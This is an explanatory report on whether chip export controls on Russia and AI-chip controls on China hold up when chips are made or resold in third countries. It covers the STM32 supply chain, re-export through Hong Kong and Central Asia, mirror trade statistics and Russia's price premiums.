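# Do semiconductor sanctions work when the hardware is made in third countries such as China?

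## How chip sanctions work and how production abroad weakens them

Semiconductor sanctions are restrictions that one or more states place on another country's access to chips, the parts built around them and the machines that make them. The usual aim is military. Missiles, drones and army radios run on much the same chips as cars and washing machines, so a country that can neither buy nor make those chips should find its weapons harder to build. The two largest current cases are Russia and China. A group of mostly Western and East Asian states has tried to cut Russia off since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI).

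These measures work only as far as the states behind them control the supply, and their control over chips is partial. European and American companies place much of their production in Asia, traders in countries outside the sanctions resell what they buy, and Chinese firms make a growing range of alternatives. *Has Russia Lost in Microelectronics?* (www1.ru, 2026), a second-hand report from a minor Russian outlet, attributes to the industry association SEMI China an estimate that China had 32% of the world's mass-market wafer capacity in 2025 and a forecast that it will have 42% by 2028. If the reported direction is right, sanctioning states can withhold a shrinking share of ordinary chips.

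### The rules and the states behind them

Export controls prohibit the sale of listed goods or technology to a country, buyer or use, or require a licence for it. "Sanctions" is a broader term, but in its narrow legal sense it means freezing the assets of people and companies or forbidding citizens to deal with them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences and keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. The Treasury keeps a separate list of blocked persons, who lose access to the American financial system.

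People often use "chip sanctions" to mean both, and both can apply to intermediaries. A trader in a third country, meaning a state that neither imposes the sanctions nor is their target, can be put on either list for shipping chips to Russia. The trader's bank is also at risk because an American executive order of December 2023 authorised penalties on foreign financial institutions that handle payments for Russia's military industry. Penalties on third-country firms and banks for dealing with a sanctioned party are called secondary sanctions.

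The sanctions coalition, the group that restricts exports to Russia, has no treaty or secretariat. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a series from the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics, lists twelve members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On paper the coalition is powerful, because it includes the home countries of most leading makers of chips and chipmaking machines. China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan are not members.

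The coalition controls far more goods than customs officers can watch closely. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan therefore drew up a shorter list, the Common High Priority (CHP) items, which identifies goods by their six-digit codes in the Harmonized System, the classification customs offices use worldwide. The law firm Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items* (2023) reports 45 codes in September 2023. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50, in four numbered tiers, two of which are split in half.

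| Tier | Codes | Goods | Why they rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits: processors and controllers, memories, amplifiers, others | Critical to precision weapons; Russia lacks production; few makers worldwide |
| 2 | 5 | Network and radio-navigation gear, some capacitors, other electrical parts | Russia may make some but prefers coalition goods |
| 3.A | 16 | Diodes, transistors, power converters, connectors, cameras | Used in weapons, but from a broader range of suppliers |
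| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optical sights, navigation instruments, aircraft parts | Mechanical and other weapon components |
| 4.A | 11 | Machines that make and test electronics | Needed to produce components |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed for precision metalwork |

The codes are broad. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers of every kind, so a washing-machine chip and a far more expensive processor can share it, and the number does not show brand or performance. Many of the listed goods are also low-technology items that American exporters need a licence to send to Russia and Belarus but not to most other countries. A distributor in Hong Kong can therefore lawfully buy a chip that no one may lawfully send on to Moscow, and the restriction applies only on the last leg of the trip, when a reseller already has the goods. The UK government warns,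 alongside its own version of the list, that Russia seeks these goods through countries that have not joined the sanctions, and it advises exporters to check where their products end up.

The foreign direct product rule is Washington's one instrument for controlling goods made abroad. It extends US licensing to those made with specified US technology, software or equipment. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* dates the two versions for Russia and Belarus to 24 February 2022, within a day of the invasion.

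The regulation published by BIS requires an American licence for any sale that meets three conditions, even if no American handles the chip. First, the item must be the direct product of US software or technology on the American control list, or come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing machines, is such a product. Second, the item must be on the control list or in annexes of goods restricted for Russia. Third, someone in the transaction must have "knowledge" that the item is going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or into a listed part made there or bound for there. The companion rule for military buyers does not require the item to be on a list. It covers almost anything made with the specified technology if a party to the deal is a Russian or Belarusian military user or procurement firm that the US government has marked on the Entity List.

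Few modern chip plants run without American tools, so sanctions on chips made with those tools cover most of the world's output on paper. They are weaker in practice because sellers may not know who the final buyer is. A distributor in Shenzhen who sells to a trading company in Hong Kong may not know about a buyer in Moscow, or may avoid finding out, and American officials have little power to inspect either firm's records.

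### One chip's journey

A chip can be made outside its manufacturer's home country and shipped from yet another country. One example is the STM32, a family of microcontrollers (small computers with processor and memory on one chip) that run pumps, air conditioners and industrial motors. Its maker is STMicroelectronics. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) reports that the company's components also turn up in the flight controller of the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone.

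Feldstein and Brauer reasonably call STMicroelectronics Swiss, since it runs its business from Geneva. But its legal seat is in Amsterdam, and a holding company ultimately controlled by the French and Italian governments owns about 27.5% of its shares, according to its annual report for 2025. Its STM32 chips use processor cores from Arm, a British designer.

The next step is wafer fabrication, in which a plant prints circuits onto silicon discs. STMicroelectronics' customer notice *TSMC (Taiwan) additional source for STM32F4 & STM32F7 listed products* lists both the company's own plant at Crolles in France and a plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, as sources for two of the series. Across all STMicroelectronics products, outside contractors supplied about a quarter of the silicon by value in 2025.

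A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into chips, encloses each in plastic with metal contacts, and tests it. Another STMicroelectronics notice lists contractors in the Philippines and Taiwan and the company's own plant in Malaysia, and adds its plant in Shenzhen, China, for extra capacity. A Chinese partner owns 40% of the Shenzhen subsidiary.

STMicroelectronics sells to more than 200,000 customers, some directly and many through distributors, which typically also stock competing brands. An electronics manufacturer then solders the chip onto a circuit board, often on contract for another company. Some of these contract manufacturers also design the device and choose its components. STMicroelectronics may therefore not know what the chip is used for.

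Such a chip can have more than one correct country of origin. The marking on the package shows the country of assembly and, separately, a code for the wafer plant, according to STMicroelectronics' guide to the codes. Customs declarations may follow a different rule. In *Country of origin issues*, a thread on the company's forum, the buyer MallikarjunSE (2025) complained that invoices and the website named different countries. A company moderator replied that silicon from France keeps its declared origin wherever it is packaged. In a later thread, *STM32H523CET Top Marking* (2026), a buyer had chips stamped CHN that the website listed as non-Chinese, which assembly in Shenzhen would explain. A chip that is legally French can therefore carry a Chinese mark, ship from Hong Kong, and bear the brand of a Dutch-registered company without anyone having falsified a document.

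### Three routes to a sanctioned buyer

The simplest way around the controls is re-export, in which a third country passes on goods it did not make. Feldstein and Brauer describe how Russian trade officials cultivated ties with the Moroccan port of Tanger Med soon after the invasion. By November 2022, electronics from China, Taiwan and elsewhere were being transferred there to ships bound for Russia. According to leaked emails, this trade was worth perhaps $10 million a year, which is small, but the method requires only a port and a willing agent.

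When a coalition firm relocates production, its chips are made in the third country. In March 2026 STMicroelectronics announced the first deliveries of STM32 microcontrollers made wholly in China. The Chinese contract chipmaker Huahong processes the wafers, and the Shenzhen plant and local contractors package them. STMicroelectronics describes the result as the "exact same design and technology" as its chips from elsewhere. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, ranks Huahong sixth among the world's contract chipmakers, with 2.5% of their revenue. The announcement covers only chips for customers in China, but this still matters for the controls because a chip made and sold there never passes through a coalition customs office. Only the manufacturer's distribution contracts and the foreign direct product rule would deter a reseller from sending it to Russia.

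In substitution, the buyer switches to a third country's own product, so the coalition firm is no longer involved. Static converters, which change one form of electric power into another inside chargers and power supplies, seem to be a clear example. In 2021 Russia bought roughly equal amounts from the coalition and from China. By 2023, Risinger and Hilgenstock found, Chinese deliveries had replaced nearly all of the coalition's volume. Some doubt remains because customs data show the exporting country but not the brand. If a German or Danish firm assembles converters in China, its goods would be counted together with those of Chinese rivals.

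A government's options depend on the route a chip takes. If the chip is re-exported, the government can press the original seller or the trader. If production has moved abroad, the government can press the brand owner, which has a legal address in the coalition. If a Chinese maker supplies a substitute, the government can do little beyond threatening that maker or its bank.

### What a neighbour's exports reveal

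A country's production of any good plus its imports must equal its exports plus domestic use plus additions to stock. If a country that makes no chips suddenly exports more of them to Russia, the extra chips must have come from abroad, apart from any it can spare from its own use or stock. The rise therefore points to an original seller in another country.

The UAE exported fifteen times as many chips to Russia in 2022 as in the year before, according to Feldstein and Brauer, so traders in Dubai were almost certainly reselling chips made elsewhere.

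The inference shows that goods were re-exported more reliably than it shows who sold them. Kazakhstan, which shares a customs union with Russia, is the country most often suspected, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found a rise in coalition shipments of wireless and network goods to members of that union. Nearly all of the rise fell under one code, for network equipment, and came mainly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. But shipments from the Netherlands, Russia's main supplier of such equipment before the war, showed no similar rise, and across the whole CHP list they saw little evidence of large-scale diversion through the customs union. Diversion through Hong Kong, the UAE and Turkey is even harder to trace, because they import so much from the coalition for their own use and for other customers that small extra shipments for Russia would not be noticeable in the total. The original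 seller of goods re-exported from Kazakhstan may also be Chinese, and so beyond the coalition's reach.

The claim that a country "makes no chips" also depends on whether packaging counts. STMicroelectronics has a plant at Bouskoura, Morocco, that packages power components, among other things, so an analyst would have to check the claim product by product.

This inference fails for a country that makes chips, because its exports may include its own production. When Chinese exports to Russia jump, the goods may be American chips that a trader bought in Shenzhen, European-brand chips from a Chinese plant, or chips designed and made in China. Export totals can't separate these, though more detailed data sometimes helps. For processors and controllers, and for the catch-all category of other integrated circuits, Hong Kong, not the mainland, took over the coalition's former volumes. Risinger and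 Hilgenstock read this as a possible sign that coalition products still make up most of the flow. That is a natural reading, since Hong Kong is a trading port with very little chip production, but mainland Chinese chips also pass through it, so the evidence supports little more than a possibility. A firmer conclusion would require other evidence, such as markings on recovered parts or records of individual sales.

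### Why Russia and Belarus have to import

Chip sanctions would not matter if Russia could make all its own chips, but it makes only some. Engineers grade chipmaking by process size in nanometres (nm), a rough index of feature size; smaller numbers mean more circuitry in the same area, and usually faster chips that use less power. Feldstein and Brauer put Russian factories at 65 nm, about fifteen years behind the United States. *Military industry is the optimal path for Belarusian microelectronics*, by the human rights and security group iSANS, gives a lower estimate: series production down to 90 nm, with finer work only at the experimental stage. The Russian government's plans fit the lower estimate better. Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024) reported an official deadline of 2028 for mass production at 65 nm at Mikron, Russia's leading plant, in Zelenograd outside Moscow. Mikron had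 agreed with STMicroelectronics in 2011 to make such chips, but the partnership stopped in 2014 after the sanctions over Crimea.

Other projects have fared worse. Angstrem, also in Zelenograd and a supplier to the Defence Ministry, guaranteed an €815 million loan for a 110 to 130 nm plant that never succeeded. It still has liabilities of 236.3 billion roubles (about $3.2 billion) and entered a court-approved rescue plan in February 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026). A new analogue chip plant in Yekaterinburg has been delayed by a year, to the end of 2027, and in January it consisted of a plot of land with utility lines, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Delays Launch of Yekaterinburg Microchip Plant to 2027* (2026). Sanctions did not cause all of this, since the Angstrem loan dates from 2008.

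Russian engineers can design chips that Russian plants cannot make, and for years they sent their designs abroad to be made. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces this practice to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left several design centres and factories in Ukraine and Belarus while many of those in Russia stagnated or closed. The Insider reports that TSMC made the Baikal and Elbrus processors until the full-scale war, when it stopped shipping them.

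Belarus is Russia's closest semiconductor partner and is also under the controls. Its one chipmaker, the state-owned Integral in Minsk, makes chips at roughly 180 to 350 nm, a 1990s level of technology. iSANS cites an estimate that Integral makes about half of the microcircuits in Russia's Kh-101 and Iskander missiles, because designers built much of the weapons' electronics around older parts. Belarus Files' *Deadly chips* (2025) counted more than 6 million Integral chips, worth over $130 million, shipped to Russia between March 2022 and June 2024. It also found that deliveries moved through intermediaries in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and China. But Belarus still has to buy some parts, which iSANS says include more complex microcontrollers, signal processors and custom communication chips. Neither Integral nor Mikron can produce the Chinese-made STM32, a 40 nm chip.

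### Ordinary chips and AI chips

Almost all of the argument so far depends on the STM32 being an ordinary chip. Many firms make comparable parts, thousands of resellers stock them, and a weapon needs only a few. Governments also cannot monitor every appliance that contains such chips. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, testified that Ukrainians had found Russian equipment full of semiconductors from dishwashers and refrigerators.

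Control at the source is at least conceivable for the advanced AI chips that the United States withholds from China, as it never was for microcontrollers. A handful of companies design the most powerful AI chips, and fewer can manufacture them. iSANS names TSMC, Samsung and China's SMIC among the very few firms able to produce chips at 7 nm, and the best AI chips use finer processes. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for the finest work. Buyers also want AI chips by the thousand, in data centres that are hard to hide. The foreign direct product rule reflects the difference between these chips and ordinary ones. For ordinary chips, the Russian version depends on knowledge that they are going to Russia or Belarus. The version for advanced computing covers chips bound for "any location worldwide" and leaves other provisions to settle which destinations need a licence.

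### Five ways to measure success

Whether controls work depends on the measure used, and people who disagree about it are often measuring different things. Five measures recur in the evidence.

Quantity is how much of a good reaches the sanctioned buyer. Trade records always give a value in dollars but are less consistent about the number of items, so many estimates of quantity actually measure spending. A fall in spending may mean fewer chips or cheaper ones. Estimates also depend on which goods and what period they cover. In March 2024, Feldstein and Brauer wrote that Russian supplies of transistors and microprocessors had returned to pre-war levels. Two years later, Risinger and Hilgenstock used all 50 CHP codes and a longer record and found that total imports had not returned to those levels.

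Price is how much more the buyer pays than others do. The standard form is the price premium:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other importers pay − 1) × 100%

A premium of 0% means the same price and 100% means double. The premium measures pressure imperfectly because two goods under the same code can differ in grade. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, before the large-scale controls, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that Russia may have been ordering better versions.

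The buyer has to settle for lower quality. Military-grade chips withstand high temperatures, but Feldstein and Brauer describe Russian manufacturers using ordinary chips and adding heat sinks and thick insulation to keep them cool. Such a switch would look like a success for the buyer in the import figures, since the chips arrived, but the weapon may be bulkier or less reliable.

Delay is the time that the controls add. An order may take weeks longer as it passes through intermediaries, or a buyer may spend years looking for a new supplier or building a plant. Hard data are scarcer on delay than on any other measure. Delay can also be the sole aim of the controls, if the sanctioning side uses the time to pull ahead.

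Final output is the number of missiles, drones or trained AI models that the target produces. It is the measure closest to what governments want to reduce, but also the hardest to interpret. Russia now spends an estimated 7.5% of its GDP on defence, and weapons output would rise under that kind of spending with or without controls. Assessments therefore have to compare actual output with an estimate of what Russia would have produced if it could still buy its chips openly.

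## Trade statistics: how much reaches Russia, from where and at what price

Russia does not publish how many missiles it builds, but trade is recorded by both the exporting and the importing country. Russia stopped releasing product-level trade figures in 2022. Its trading partners' export reports show Russian purchases of CHP items falling by more than half and staying down for long periods. That is probably about right for most of the list but wrong for chips, because Russian import records point to far larger deliveries than the exporters declared, many of them by way of Hong Kong. Russia also pays much more for many goods than it used to, so part of its spending goes to higher prices rather than more goods.

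### Counting from the other side of the border

Mirror statistics estimate a country's imports from what its partners report exporting to it. To find Russia's imports of a product in a given month, an analyst adds up every other country's reported exports to Russia under that customs code. Risinger and Hilgenstock take most of these reports from UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, and supplement them with figures from Chinese and Taiwanese customs. The Chinese customs figures differ by well under 1% from those China eventually sends to the UN, so they can safely be used in their place.

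The total is missing data from some countries. The UAE reports no product-level trade, and an earlier investigation by the Kyiv institute put its share of Russia's CHP imports at about 5% in 2023. Vietnam's reports stop in December 2023 and Kazakhstan's in February 2024. Thailand's stop in February 2025, when its CHP sales to Russia reached a monthly record of $32 million. Hong Kong's recent reports are only partial. Still, when Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock checked the first 2026 tracker's coverage against International Monetary Fund (IMF) trade totals, the countries that report, sometimes late, accounted for 97–98% of Russia's imports of all goods.

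That check is weaker than it looks, because the IMF's totals rest largely on the same partner reports. The Russian Telegram channel Tvyordye Tsifry ("Hard Figures") gives a lower estimate, published in Kommersant's *Импорт минеральных продуктов в РФ вырос более чем втрое* (2026). Its analysts use reports from more than 50 partners, which now cover about 70% of Russia's imports, down from over 80% before 2022. They attribute the drop to trade moving towards countries that do not promptly publish figures by partner. Countries that report late probably explain much of the gap between 70% and 97%, but nobody yet knows what their figures will show.

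False export declarations are harder to spot than missing data. A trader who fears American penalties can put another destination or a less sensitive product on the export form, and the statistics will then show a fall in sales to Russia that never took place. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock also compared Comtrade with individual Russian customs records and found a gap too wide to be explained by shipping costs, which import figures include and export figures do not. China and Hong Kong seemed to be two important sources of the gap.

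### What the exporters reported

According to the partners' figures, Russia's CHP imports fell to well under half their pre-invasion average soon after February 2022. Chinese deliveries brought a partial recovery from late 2022. Sales from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland, previously the largest coalition exporters, collapsed at once, while South Korea and Taiwan kept reporting meaningful amounts until early 2023. Russia seems to have stockpiled before the invasion, as its imports of integrated circuits from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. Such a stockpile would have softened the first months of shortage, and the extra purchases inflate any "pre-war level" that includes the months when they were made.

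China's share of the trade rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, but its deliveries grew much less, because most of the change in share came from the coalition's departure. For example, if total imports fell from 100 to 50 and China supplied 80% of what remained, its deliveries would have risen from 25–30 to 40. That is an increase of 33–60%, while its share roughly tripled.

Parts for transmission, radar and display equipment are among the most valuable codes on the list. China's share of Russia's imports of these parts rose from 39% before the war to 81% in 2025, but the dollar value of its deliveries fell by more than half. Its share rose because coalition suppliers and Vietnam dropped out, and China did not make up for the lost supply.

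Imports of other goods held up better. Risinger and Hilgenstock found higher reported imports than before the controls in only one tier, computer-controlled machine tools and their parts. Russia also replaced most of its Western bearings and optical parts without relying much on China, as Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand took over much of the trade. Malaysian sales of these goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Because Kazakhstan and Thailand have stopped reporting trade data, the Kyiv researchers think it likely that Russia's total imports in this tier have hardly declined.

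A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the controls from everything else that hit Russian trade in 2022, such as the departure of Western firms and the trouble with payments. Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, tried to isolate the controls by comparing sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones. The two economists, from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), took monthly exports to Russia of 772 types of machinery and electrical goods between 2018 and 2023. Their data covered 26 sanctioning and 14 non-sanctioning countries, and for each group they estimated

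log(exports) = β × (after February 2022 × sanctioned good) + fixed effects + error

The fixed effects control for anything that affects all of a country's exports in a given month, such as its exchange rate, and anything constant about its sales of one product. The coefficient β is a difference-in-differences estimate of how much more the sanctioned goods changed than the others. As a percentage, this is (e^β − 1) × 100.

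For the sanctioning countries, β was −1.48, meaning that their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by nearly 80% relative to unsanctioned technology. The relative fall was about 98% for high-priority battlefield items, the forerunner of the CHP list. The sanctioning countries have clearly stopped selling such goods directly. The estimate understates their withdrawal, because their sales of unsanctioned technology also halved.

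The evidence for strong trade diversion depends on the estimation method. In one estimate, non-sanctioning countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose about 29% relative to unsanctioned goods, and their exports of battlefield items more than doubled relative to unsanctioned goods. Korhonen and Simola repeated the estimate with a method that better handles the many months in which a country sells none of a product, and that in practice gives large flows more weight. The extra growth then disappeared for sanctioned goods as a whole and for battlefield items, and remained only for a residual group of other sanctioned technology.

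Their dollar totals fit the second result. These 14 countries' average monthly sales of sanctioned goods rose by a third, from $2.4 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2023, while their sales of unsanctioned technology rose by two-thirds, from $0.6 billion to $1.0 billion. So third countries expanded their trade with Russia overall, and the surge specific to sanctioned goods came mostly from many small flows. Together the two groups of countries sold Russia 27% less sanctioned technology by value in 2023 than in 2021. The fall was smaller for this list of 443 products than for the CHP list, as one would expect if the coalition controls the military items more tightly.

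### Converters and chips

Whether the controls can still work depends partly on whose goods China and Hong Kong are sending to Russia. China had already displaced the coalition as a supplier of static converters by 2023, and it accounted for 95% of Russia's imports of them in 2025. Hong Kong took the coalition's place in supplying processors and other integrated circuits. This suggests that China sells Russia its own converters while traders in Hong Kong re-export Western chips.

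Records of individual sales support that reading for chips, at least in the early war years. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, used Russian customs records that often name the brand. Chinese brands made up less than 10% of Russia's chip imports, although their share had grown since 2022. Four American companies (Intel, Analog Devices, AMD and Texas Instruments) accounted for 73.5% in 2020, 60.6% in 2022 and 40.5% in 2023. More of the 2023 records gave no brand, so the drop that year may be smaller than it seems.

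*Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) cites work by Bilousova and colleagues that found the same split. They estimated that about 10% of the critical components Russia imported from China had originated in other countries, compared with 55% of the semiconductors. Neither set of records shows where the chips physically came from, since coalition firms have many of theirs made or packaged in Asia. Both sets are also at least three years old, a long time given how quickly China's chip industry has been growing.

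Simola also calculated a "substitution ratio", which divides the value of Russia's total imports of a product in the first half of 2023 by the value two years earlier. In data reported by exporters, processors and controllers had some of the lowest ratios. Machines for making semiconductors had some of the highest, at somewhere between two and four, as did lathes and signal generators. Russia was therefore spending far more on equipment for domestic production. Because prices also changed, the ratios don't show how much the quantity of equipment changed.

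### Kazakhstan and the other neighbours

According to Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2023), journalists traced $296 million worth of computers from neighbouring Kazakhstan to Russia in 2022, up from exports of $127,000 in 2021. Kazakhstan's computer imports had risen sevenfold, to $1.2 billion. On one day that December, one supplier, EltexAlatau, sent more than 100 shipments of dual-use electronics, which have both civilian and military uses.

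A rise of more than two thousand times is good evidence of re-export, but a poor guide to how much of the lost Western supply came back this way. Simola calculated an upper limit for EU goods sent through seven countries in the Caucasus, Central Asia and the surrounding region (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova and Uzbekistan), comparing the first halves of 2021 and 2023. EU exports of battlefield items to Russia fell by 97%. EU exports of the same items to the seven countries rose by 145%, but from such a low base that the increase equalled only 13% of what Russia had lost. Even if the seven had sent every item on, Russia would still have received 76% less from the EU than before.

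The ceiling is low even under that deliberately extreme assumption, but it is much higher for some products. For spherical roller bearings, signal generators, telescopic sights and certain multimeters, the extra EU exports to the region equalled 40–65% of the decline in direct sales to Russia. Kyrgyzstan supplied 34% of Russia's reported imports of amplifier chips. For some types of integrated circuit, the seven countries sold Russia more than they had bought from the EU, so some of the supply must have come from elsewhere, quite possibly China. Some direct sales also continued. EU exports to Russia of instruments for measuring semiconductor devices more than doubled, largely because of Slovenia.

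The seven countries together supplied 4–8% of Russia's sanctioned technology in 2023, depending on the product group. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were among the coalition members most likely to redirect CHP exports to Russia's customs-union partners, but the amounts are often too small to tell where the goods ended up. The 2026 trackers also found little diversion from the coalition, but coalition export figures do not cover Chinese goods that cross Kazakhstan.

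Routes through third countries can also open and close within months. In 2023 India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of diodes, connectors, cameras and similar components. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, second only to China's, then fell to $7 million in September. In July the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, had reportedly written to the Indian Banks' Association with a thinly veiled threat against banks that handled payments for these sales. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock attribute the drop mainly to the American threat, though they allow that Russia and India also had reasons to rebalance their trade.

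### Two records of the same chips

Kossek and Stewart compared exporters' reports with Russia's import records for integrated circuits, the top tier of the list, and got opposite results. In the exporters' reports, Russia bought $80–100 million of chips a month before the war, with a peak above $160 million in December 2021, and a third to a half as much in 2022 and 2023. In Russia's records, imports were between $50 million and $150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021. They rose after March 2022 to nearly $300 million in December 2022, fell to around $200 million a month in the first half of 2023, and were close to $300 million again that December.

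Several things could explain both pictures. The simplest is concealment, since an exporter risks American penalties by naming Russia on a form, while a Russian importer has no such reason to hide the goods from Russian customs. Kossek and Stewart describe the sellers as short-lived trading companies, mostly in Hong Kong and mainland China, and say new ones appear soon after the US Treasury sanctions the old ones.

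The chips may also never pass through the place where the seller has its office. In some versions of the customs data, imports from Hong Kong fall sharply from March 2023, and imports from Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam, Thailand and the United States replace them. Kossek and Stewart sorted the same records by the supplier's address and found that Hong Kong firms still made almost all of the sales. A chip packaged in Malaysia and sold by a Hong Kong company can be recorded as Malaysian in Russian customs data and may not appear in Hong Kong's trade statistics at all.

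Middlemen's mark-ups can widen the gap even if no more chips are shipped. If a distributor declares $100 at the first sale and the last of several middlemen bills the Russian buyer $250, both may have reported the price honestly. Russian importers might also overstate prices to move money abroad. Import records are therefore more reliable for identifying the goods that reached Russia than for estimating their value.

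The Kyiv institute has since mostly sided with the import records. In October 2026, KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) combined exporters' reports with individual import transactions and reached results quite unlike those of the institute's trackers earlier in the year. Total CHP imports in 2023 may have matched or even exceeded the pre-war level before declining in 2024. Hong Kong's declared sales to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, while its estimated sales may have roughly doubled. For chips, network equipment and discrete components, the import transactions came to three or four times Hong Kong's declared exports.

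Much of the correction is in chips. The institute put the gap between declared and estimated trade at $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, compared with less than $1 billion for the whole coalition. China's gap is almost entirely in Tier 1, the only tier in which estimated imports have consistently exceeded the pre-war level. In its first tracker of 2026, the institute had concluded that Russia could not easily buy Western products through Hong Kong, but that conclusion no longer looks reliable.

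The new estimate also has a weakness, because the transaction records available to outsiders have been incomplete since 2023. Some of the apparent decline in 2024 could therefore reflect missing records. But other work supports the estimate's main point. Borin and colleagues, whom Simola also cites, compared customs records with mirror statistics in 2023 and found similar trends for most technology goods, with semiconductors as the notable exception.

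The estimates are in dollars, however, and Kossek and Stewart's customs records show that the value of Russia's chip imports rose after the invasion while their net weight fell slightly below the earlier trend. If weight is a fair stand-in for number, Russia was getting roughly as many chips as before and paying about twice as much for them. This fits more of the evidence than either a collapse or a boom in supply. Russia may still not have had enough chips, since its arms factories were expanding. Trade data don't track chips after they enter the country, so only company records can show which factories went short.

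Press reports often put China's role higher than any of these sources. In spring 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that more than 90% of the sanctioned technology entering Russia came through China, up from about 80% a year earlier. They attributed the rise to the EU's crackdown on other routes. Kyiv Post, relaying the story, noted that there was no detailed breakdown of the goods. The Moscow Times (2026) cited a much lower Chinese share from Russia's Gaidar Institute, 36% in 2025, but that figure covers all imports, including clothes and cars.

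| What counts as the total | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All goods, 2025 | 36% | The Moscow Times |
| All goods, January to September 2026 | nearly 40% | Kommersant |
| CHP items, as exporters report them | 75–85% | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| CHP items, with import transactions added | 50–70%, depending on the month | KSE Institute |
| "Sanctioned technologies" that come through China, 2026 | more than 90% | Kyiv Post |

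The 90% figure may be consistent with the Kyiv estimates. Goods that come "through" China may include those that pass through Hong Kong, which the Kyiv researchers count separately. Adding Hong Kong's undeclared sales to a Chinese share of 50–70% could bring the total close to 90%, but nobody can check this without a list of goods. The share also doesn't measure quantity, as the radar parts showed. The only indicator of the direction of trade in 2026 is a broad one. China's exports of all goods to Russia rose by more than 20% in the first half of the year, to $61 billion, after a fall in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026).

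### What Russia pays

The size of Russia's price premium depends on which prices serve as the comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated it in two main ways:

premium on Chinese goods = (price Russia pays China ÷ price China's other customers pay China − 1) × 100%

premium across all suppliers = (price Russia pays all suppliers ÷ price all other importers pay all suppliers − 1) × 100%

The premium on Chinese goods reached about 300% in 2025, or four times the baseline price. Across all suppliers, the premium stayed below 50% for most of the war.

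Russia's premium on Chinese goods can be much larger than its overall premium, even though China supplies most of the goods, because the two are measured against different prices. For example, Chinese factories might sell a power converter to other customers for $10 when the world average, which includes German and Danish makes, is $30. If Russia pays a Chinese factory $40, its premium is 300% over China's other customers and 33% over the world average. Russia's other suppliers also lower the overall premium. In these data, they sold Russia network and radio equipment at a discount and discrete components at close to the world price.

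Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated these averages using only trade for which countries report the number of items, about 76% of the total by value. They capped extreme prices at the 90th percentile and weighted each good by quantity, so cheap goods that Russia buys in bulk have the most influence. They do not claim that the results are statistically significant or prove that the controls caused the rise. The American order of December 2023 that threatened foreign banks had no immediate effect on the premium, though it might have raised it.

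A later BOFIT study by Korhonen and Simola, which the press reported in November 2025, instead measured how much prices had risen since 2021. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese export prices to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9%. The Moscow Times (2025) specifies that the 87% refers to goods under export controls. Turkish sellers raised their prices to Russia for sanctioned goods by 25–55% relative to other exports. Across 14 supplying countries, the price of controlled goods rose by 75%, while the price of Russia's other imports did not change.

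Simola found a similar pattern earlier in a smaller sample. Among 34 controlled products from China, the median price to Russia rose by 78% between the first halves of 2021 and 2023, compared with 12% for other buyers. For 82 products from Turkey, the rises were 80% and 19%.

The 87% rise measures how much Russia's price changed over time, while the 300% premium measures how far it exceeds the price others pay. If Russia's price is 1.87 times what it was and everyone else's is 1.09 times, Russia's price relative to theirs has risen by a factor of 1.72. To reach four times the others' price, Russia would have had to start at 2.3 times, a premium of about 130% in 2021. Russia already paid China a premium that year, perhaps partly because its orders were too small to earn a discount. Differences in period, weighting and product list account for the rest of the gap between the two figures. The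 BOFIT study concentrated on machinery and mechanical appliances, whereas the CHP list ranges from chips to bearings.

Ball bearings show how spending can mislead. According to Ukrinform's summary, the value of Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings was 76% higher in 2024 than in 2021, while the volume was 13% lower. Dividing one by the other gives the change in the price per unit:

1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02

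The unit price of bearings doubled. Russia was paying far more for fewer of them, so looking only at dollar values would give the false impression that China had increased its deliveries. A senior Western official told the Financial Times that he would rather cut Russia off completely, but that Chinese companies "fleecing the Russians" was a pretty good outcome.

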